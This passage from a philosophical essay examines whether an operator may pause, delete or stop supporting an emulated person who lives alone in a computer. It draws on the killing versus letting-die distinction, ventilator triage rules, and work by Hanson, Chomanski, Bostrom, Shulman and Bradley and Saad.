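A pause already frees the processors, so the only extra thing deletion frees is storage space. Let r be the chance that someone will restart the recluse and let them live their 40 years, and let s be the value of the storage space they take up, counting each year of their life as one unit. Deletion is better than a pause only if s is greater than 40r. If s is a hundredth of a unit, r would have to be below 0.025%, or one in 4,000. An operator who can influence the restart can't just take a low r as given, since they could raise it by leaving instructions, setting aside money or putting a date in the calendar.

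Storage doesn't justify an indefinite pause, though. With r at 5%, the new use of the hardware would still have to be worth more than the 38 units the recluse would lose on average, and the recluse would still not have agreed to it. A pause with a reliable end is much easier to defend. Suppose other people need the machine for 18 hours a day. The operator could pause the recluse for those hours and run them at normal speed for the other six, so that they lived their 40 subjective years over 160 calendar years. The recluse would never notice the gaps, and would lose nothing as long as the machine, or another like it, remained available for the full 160 years.

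## Who has a claim on the hardware, 1994 to 2026

If the recluse is to run for six hours a day over 160 years, somebody has to keep a machine working for that long. An emulated person needs hardware, electricity and maintenance throughout their life, and someone else may provide all three. The owner of the machine can therefore argue that shutting it down isn't killing the recluse, only ceasing to pay for what keeps them alive. This defence doesn't depend on whether the recluse is conscious or whether death harms them.

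### Killing and withdrawing support

McMahan (1993) proposed a test for cases like this in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*. Removing life-saving aid counts as killing if the aid was already working, complete and self-sustaining, and as letting die if the aid was still in progress and needed more from the person withdrawing it.

Suppose a climber is hanging from a rope that a passer-by has tied to a tree. The rope holds without further help, so if the passer-by comes back and unties it, they kill the climber. If the passer-by is instead holding the rope and lets go, then by McMahan's test they let the climber die. They may have acted terribly in both cases.

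An owner who pays the recluse's electricity bill every month and then stops is letting the recluse die. But if the recluse runs on solar panels that the owner installed years ago and that need no attention, taking them down is killing. Erasing the recluse's file also looks like killing, because the file needs almost nothing from the owner to stay on the disk. So the owner's defence covers cutting the power much better than it covers deletion. Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar point in her 1971 essay on abortion, where she imagined a sick violinist whom strangers have connected to your kidneys. She thought you could unplug yourself, but would have no right to cut his throat if he survived.

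Who supplies the aid also matters. If the recluse's sister pays the bill and a neighbour cuts the cable, the neighbour can't claim to be withdrawing help, because he never gave any. Kaufman doesn't say who owns the machine, so the person who proposes the shutdown could be in the neighbour's position.

It also matters whether the recluse could live without this owner. If a charity has a spare machine, the owner can hand over the file, and the recluse can continue living there unharmed. If there is no other machine, freeing the hardware ends the recluse's life. An owner who started the emulation also bears more responsibility than one who found it running, because starting it created someone who would need a machine.

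Not everyone thinks the classification matters. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels (1979) defended what he called the Equivalence Thesis, that letting people die is in itself as bad as killing them. He admitted that this idea was radical and, if true, would mean that some of our intuitions were mistaken. McMahan keeps the distinction but recognises that many other factors affect whether a lethal act is wrong. One of them is surely the burden of continuing to help. Someone who lets go of a rope because it is tearing their hands has a much better excuse than someone who wants to use it as a washing line. An owner who wants the hardware to process invoices is closer to the second person.

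### Taking a ventilator from one patient for another

Doctors have argued about a similar choice, whether to take a hospital's only ventilator from a patient who is using it and give it to someone with a better chance of survival. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that doctors could justifiably do this during a pandemic because doing the most good with scarce equipment was so important. They added that patients should be told on admission that this could happen. Supporters of this view often say that if doctors could have refused someone a ventilator at the start, they can also take it away later.

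Opponents reply that the first patient has a claim the newcomer lacks. Doctors normally withdraw a ventilator because the patient has refused it or because it no longer helps. In this case it is helping, the patient wants it, and the doctor removes it for someone else's sake. Under McMahan's test, the removal would probably count as letting die if the hospital has to keep staffing and maintaining the machine, but opponents can accept that and still think the patient has been wronged.

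Official rules have differed too. Under New York State's 2015 guidelines, doctors reassess patients after 48 and 120 hours and may reassign a ventilator if a patient isn't improving enough. They may not take ventilators from people who depend on them at home or in long-term care, unless those people come to an acute hospital. Germany passed a law in 2022 that forbade hospitals to take intensive care away from one patient to give it to another. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law's triage rules in 2025 because the federal parliament had no power to make them, so the ruling didn't settle the ethical question.

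The recluse is more like a person who uses a ventilator at home than a hospital patient. Both have built a life around the machine, and nobody told either of them that they had it on a 48-hour trial. The ventilator dispute is about taking a machine from one patient to save another. Nobody in it thinks that a hospital could take a working ventilator from a patient to free the power outlet for office use.

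### Earning the cost of staying alive

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes an economy in which emulated people have to pay for their own hardware. An emulated contract lawyer considers letting someone copy her. The copy would own nothing at first and might have to borrow money for its brain and body, but the lawyer might agree if she expected its wages to cover the loan and a life worth living. If even a few emulated lawyers reasoned like this, they would keep making copies until wages fell close to the lowest that any of them would accept.

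Some copies would run out of money and have to be "evicted" from their hardware. Many people would refuse to make a copy that faced this risk. Others might think eviction not much worse than drinking too much and forgetting a party, because they would lose only their experiences since they were last copied. Hanson expects people with the second attitude to become more common, because they would take more of the gambles that pay off.

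This is a prediction about who would multiply, and it doesn't show that eviction is harmless, just as recruiting only fearless soldiers doesn't make battles safer. But a copy who remembers accepting the gamble has a weaker complaint than someone who never agreed to it. The recluse, who woke up in a computer after an accident, may not have agreed to any such gamble, since Kaufman doesn't mention a loan.

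The recluse would do badly in Hanson's economy. He expects competition to eliminate "frills" like decades of private contentment, and the recluse earns nothing, so they would have to live on savings. If a year at normal speed costs $1,000 and savings earn 5% a year after inflation, the recluse needs $20,000 to live on the interest for as long as machines and markets last.

How much money a recluse needs also depends on running speed. Hanson points out that interest rates seem lower to someone who runs fast, because less interest accrues in each subjective year. If hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, a recluse running 100 times faster than normal needs $2 million, while one running ten times slower needs $2,000. A recluse with no appointments to keep could therefore avoid eviction by slowing down.

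Hanson thinks that treating emulated people "as just software someone owns" might be especially unwise. He argues that segregated groups are more likely to rebel, so the best way to keep the peace is to let emulated people live, trade and borrow alongside everyone else. This gives society a good reason to treat emulated workers well, but it gives the recluse little protection, because someone with no contact with others is unlikely to start a revolt.

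### Patients whom nobody may unplug

Sandberg warned that protecting emulated people could be expensive if researchers may not shut down damaged emulations. In his 2014 paper, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he says that researchers might have to support many emulated "patients" who use significant resources, contribute nothing to the research and have no realistic chance of a cure.

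Sandberg's principle of assuming the most requires only equal treatment, so it doesn't forbid every shutdown. If a doctor may withdraw treatment from a dying human at their request, an operator could presumably do the same for an emulated person. But an operator can cheaply store an emulated patient until somebody finds a cure, which a hospital can't do with a human. The recluse, by contrast, is well and happy but useless to everyone else, and we don't accept uselessness as a reason to take a human off life support.

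Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) quotes Sandberg's proposal to give emulated people legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, "since it is in a sense their physical bodies." This would help explain why a company that sold someone a pacemaker can't switch it off when the payments stop. But an emulated person might be able to move to another computer, while a person can't move to another body. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman suggest that such a move can give people what they want from survival, and needn't be objectionable if they consent. If that's right, the recluse has a strong claim to some adequate machine but a weaker claim to the one they're running on.

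### Institutions for people who depend on a machine

Chomanski starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. You are vulnerable to someone if you lack something you need to flourish, you can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. Chomanski makes this a matter of degree. You are less vulnerable if more people could supply what you need, if you need it less, or if the supplier is less free to refuse. The recluse needs a running computer to live at all. If one owner controls the only machine and answers to nobody, the recluse is about as vulnerable as a person can be.

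Chomanski explores when it is acceptable to put someone in this position by imagining a genie who makes an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child by pressing a button. Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world can be relied on to do what justice requires, but not if people there enjoy making others suffer. In our world, the answer depends on whether institutions can stop him from abusing his power. Chomanski concludes that protecting emulated people depends mainly on designing institutions, since we can't count on every owner to be good.

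Chomanski doubts that licensing, research ethics boards or an equivalent of child protection services would work well, because the people who ran them could also be selfish or ignorant. Voters could in principle hold those people to account, but he suspects that few would bother to check how emulated people were doing. He prefers to have protectors compete. Emulated people could pay agencies to protect them and switch if an agency did a bad job, or they could choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes.

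This suits Hanson's contract lawyer much better than it suits the recluse, who has no income and would have to break their silence to complain. Chomanski notes that if emulation preserves identity, people could sign up with an agency before the scan. For emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. The same arrangement might work for someone who can speak but has chosen not to.

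Competition also protects only people who can pay. If wages fall as far as Hanson predicts, many emulated people will be unable to afford an agency, including those who most need protection. A public guarantee of hardware would fix this, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction. Otherwise someone could make a million copies of themselves overnight, and the state would have to support them all.

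Bostrom and Shulman also think that society must be able to inspect privately owned computers, because an owner could imprison or murder people inside one without anybody seeing. They suggest a digital inspector that reports whether a crime is taking place and then forgets everything else. It could confirm that the recluse was still running without anyone outside learning what they were doing, so the recluse might not have to give up solitude for safety.

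### Minds that make better use of the machine

Someone might agree that the recluse has a claim to the hardware but argue that others have a stronger one. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds might need fewer resources than humans, think faster, feel more intense pleasure or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, a total of 120 months of life.

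The recluse could lose this comparison, because an emulation that copies a brain in fine detail may need far more computing power than a mind designed from scratch. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead to the frequent erasure of "obsolete" minds to free hardware for more productive ones. They add that someone who dies young when they could have lived a long time may have an especially strong claim to more resources. So the ease of replacing digital minds could be a reason to protect them.

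They also argue that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. Even if nobody may kill anyone to free up a machine, there will still be new machines, public money and natural resources to distribute, and if a given amount does a super-beneficiary far more good, most moral views will give that some weight. This seems right, but as with Kent's Alice and Bob, a reason to give someone the next machine isn't by itself a reason to take one that the recluse is using.

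In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman point out that a compromise might sacrifice very little. They compare giving all resources to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99% and leaving 0.01% for humans. Even someone who cares only about total welfare should think the second option about 99.99% as good as the first. If a society has 10,000 equally powerful machines and the recluse occupies one, the super-beneficiaries lose a ten-thousandth of what they could have had.

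### What to keep when a program stops

Bostrom and Shulman also discuss deleting present AI systems, though their suggestions are tentative and they think it unclear whether any such system is conscious. They list "frequent killing and replacement" among the features of current training that would be extremely unethical if done to humans. They recommend that developers of the most advanced systems permanently store the full state of each running instance when it ends or, if that costs too much, enough information to reconstruct the state exactly, such as the original model, the random seeds and any input that affected the program. They suggest that it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of a system's running budget on this storage.

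For a recluse who costs $1,000 a year to run, that would be $1 a year. The second-best option would be unusually easy in this case. Because nothing has come in from outside since the isolation began, an operator who kept the program, its starting state and the random seeds could recover everything that followed by running it all again. After ten subjective years of solitude, the rerun would take ten more years of computing at the original speed, which would be expensive for an operator who deleted the recluse to save money. Someone would also presumably live through those years a second time.

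### Deleting copies of Emma

The owner might say that engineers delete programs all the time and that developing emulations would be impossible otherwise. Bradley and Saad consider this kind of defence in a story about an imaginary company called OpenMind, which builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. While training her to be safe and useful, the company routinely deletes copies of her and leaves nothing of them behind. Bradley and Saad argue that each copy is a distinct person, at least in the later stages, and that "wrongful destruction", their term for destroying a person without a special justification, is seriously wrong according to common sense.

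The company could plead self-defence, since a badly trained emulation might be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reject this because many of the copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and the later ones posed no immediate threat. Killing them was like assassinating innocent scientists because their skills could one day cause a catastrophe. It is also hard for the company to justify killing people it created in order to remove a danger it caused.

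Another defence is that Emma's life is good overall and that she would never have existed without the company. Bradley and Saad answer that we can't usually excuse harming people by pointing to benefits we have given them. Helping a colleague get a pay rise, for example, doesn't entitle someone to steal from her. They are also sceptical of the argument that less scrupulous companies will get ahead if OpenMind treats its emulations well, since every company could make the same argument and so create the race it fears.

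They also don't think backups solve the problem. The company would have to decide when to make one, and it would need a plan to keep anyone from eventually destroying the backups too. They worry that saving more versions of Emma would mean more wrongful creation.

The defence they find most promising is that the company treats the copies so badly that death is better for them. This might excuse the killing, but the company would have to admit to the suffering, deception and confinement that made the copies' lives so bad. The recluse's owner can't use this defence, because the recluse is delighted with their life. The owner can't claim self-defence either, because the recluse is alone in a sealed program and threatens nobody.

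Bradley and Saad extend their argument to advanced AI systems that developers may build in the near future without copying a brain. They think that if there is a non-negligible chance that such a system has interests that matter morally, there is a strong presumption against training it in ways that destroy copies of it, unless developers take adequate precautions.

### Four versions of the recluse's case

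Suppose first that the recluse bought the machine and paid in advance for its electricity. The person who wants the hardware is then taking someone else's property, and can't use their best excuse, that they are only withdrawing their own support. By McMahan's test, the shutdown is killing. The recluse's right to life doesn't come from the payment, so a refund wouldn't help unless the recluse could use it to buy another machine in time.

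The recluse might also own the computer but run out of money to pay a data centre for power. The centre may have no duty to supply power for free, but it would still have no right to wipe the recluse's disk, just as a garage has no right to crush a car because its owner is behind with the parking fees.

In the second version, the owner runs the recluse as charity, so the cost to the owner matters far more. Stopping is callous if the electricity costs $1,000 a year and the owner is rich, but it is hard to insist that an owner who will lose their house carry on for another forty years. How the owner came to be responsible also matters. Someone who started the emulation is a bit like a parent, and can't escape that responsibility by saying that the recluse would never have existed otherwise. Someone who bought a bankrupt hospital's computers and found a person on one of them did nothing to create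 that person's need for support.

Even an owner who is entitled to stop running the program should first try to find someone else to run it. That probably means messaging the recluse, who asked not to be contacted. But most people who want to be left alone would make an exception for the news that they are about to die. The recluse may have savings or a friend with a spare machine, and the owner can't know there is no alternative without asking. If nobody will run the program, the owner should at least hand over or store the file instead of deleting it.

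The third version adds a promise. The owner told the accident victim, "I'll keep you running for as long as you like." Bostrom and Shulman mention promises as an example of a moral reason that doesn't depend only on consequences. The owner of the charity machine could stop when the burden became heavy, but an owner who makes a promise has agreed to bear some burden. The recluse may also have relied on the promise. Without it, they might have bought their own machine or kept in touch with people who could help.

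Breaking the promise might still count as letting die under McMahan's test, because the owner has to keep supplying power. But it could be nearly as bad as killing, as when a babysitter lets a child starve. Only the recluse can release the owner from the promise, and staying silent doesn't do that. If the recluse is a new person rather than the accident victim, the promise was still meant to protect them, even though the owner didn't make it to them. An emergency can justify breaking a promise, but wanting to use the computer for something else is not an emergency.

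In the fourth version, another emulated person already exists and will be lost unless they get this machine. This changes the benefit of freeing the hardware more than any other version does. Unlike a replacement the operator could choose not to create, the newcomer has a life to lose, just as the recluse does, so the operator can't avoid harm by leaving everything as it is.

Often the two could share the machine by taking turns, which patients who need a ventilator all the time can't do. Suppose the machine will last 40 years and can run one person at a time at normal speed. With equal turns, each gets 20 subjective years. If the newcomer has only 10 good years left, the recluse could pause for 10 years and then have the remaining 30. Someone should ask the recluse first, because they would lose some of their future, but they might well agree to give up 10 years to save a life.

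If sharing is impossible and each would lose 40 years, the outcome is equally bad whichever of them dies. There is then no reason to take the machine from the recluse, and their already using it is at least some reason not to. The choice becomes harder if the machine could save five people who each need much less computing power. An owner who has been supporting the recluse as charity could reasonably decide to support the five instead, much as some hospitals may move a ventilator. An owner who promised the recluse a machine would have to break that promise, which five lives might justify. But if the recluse owns the machine, saving the five means killing the recluse and taking their property, and most people who think a surgeon mustn't cut up one patient to save five others will think this is wrong too.
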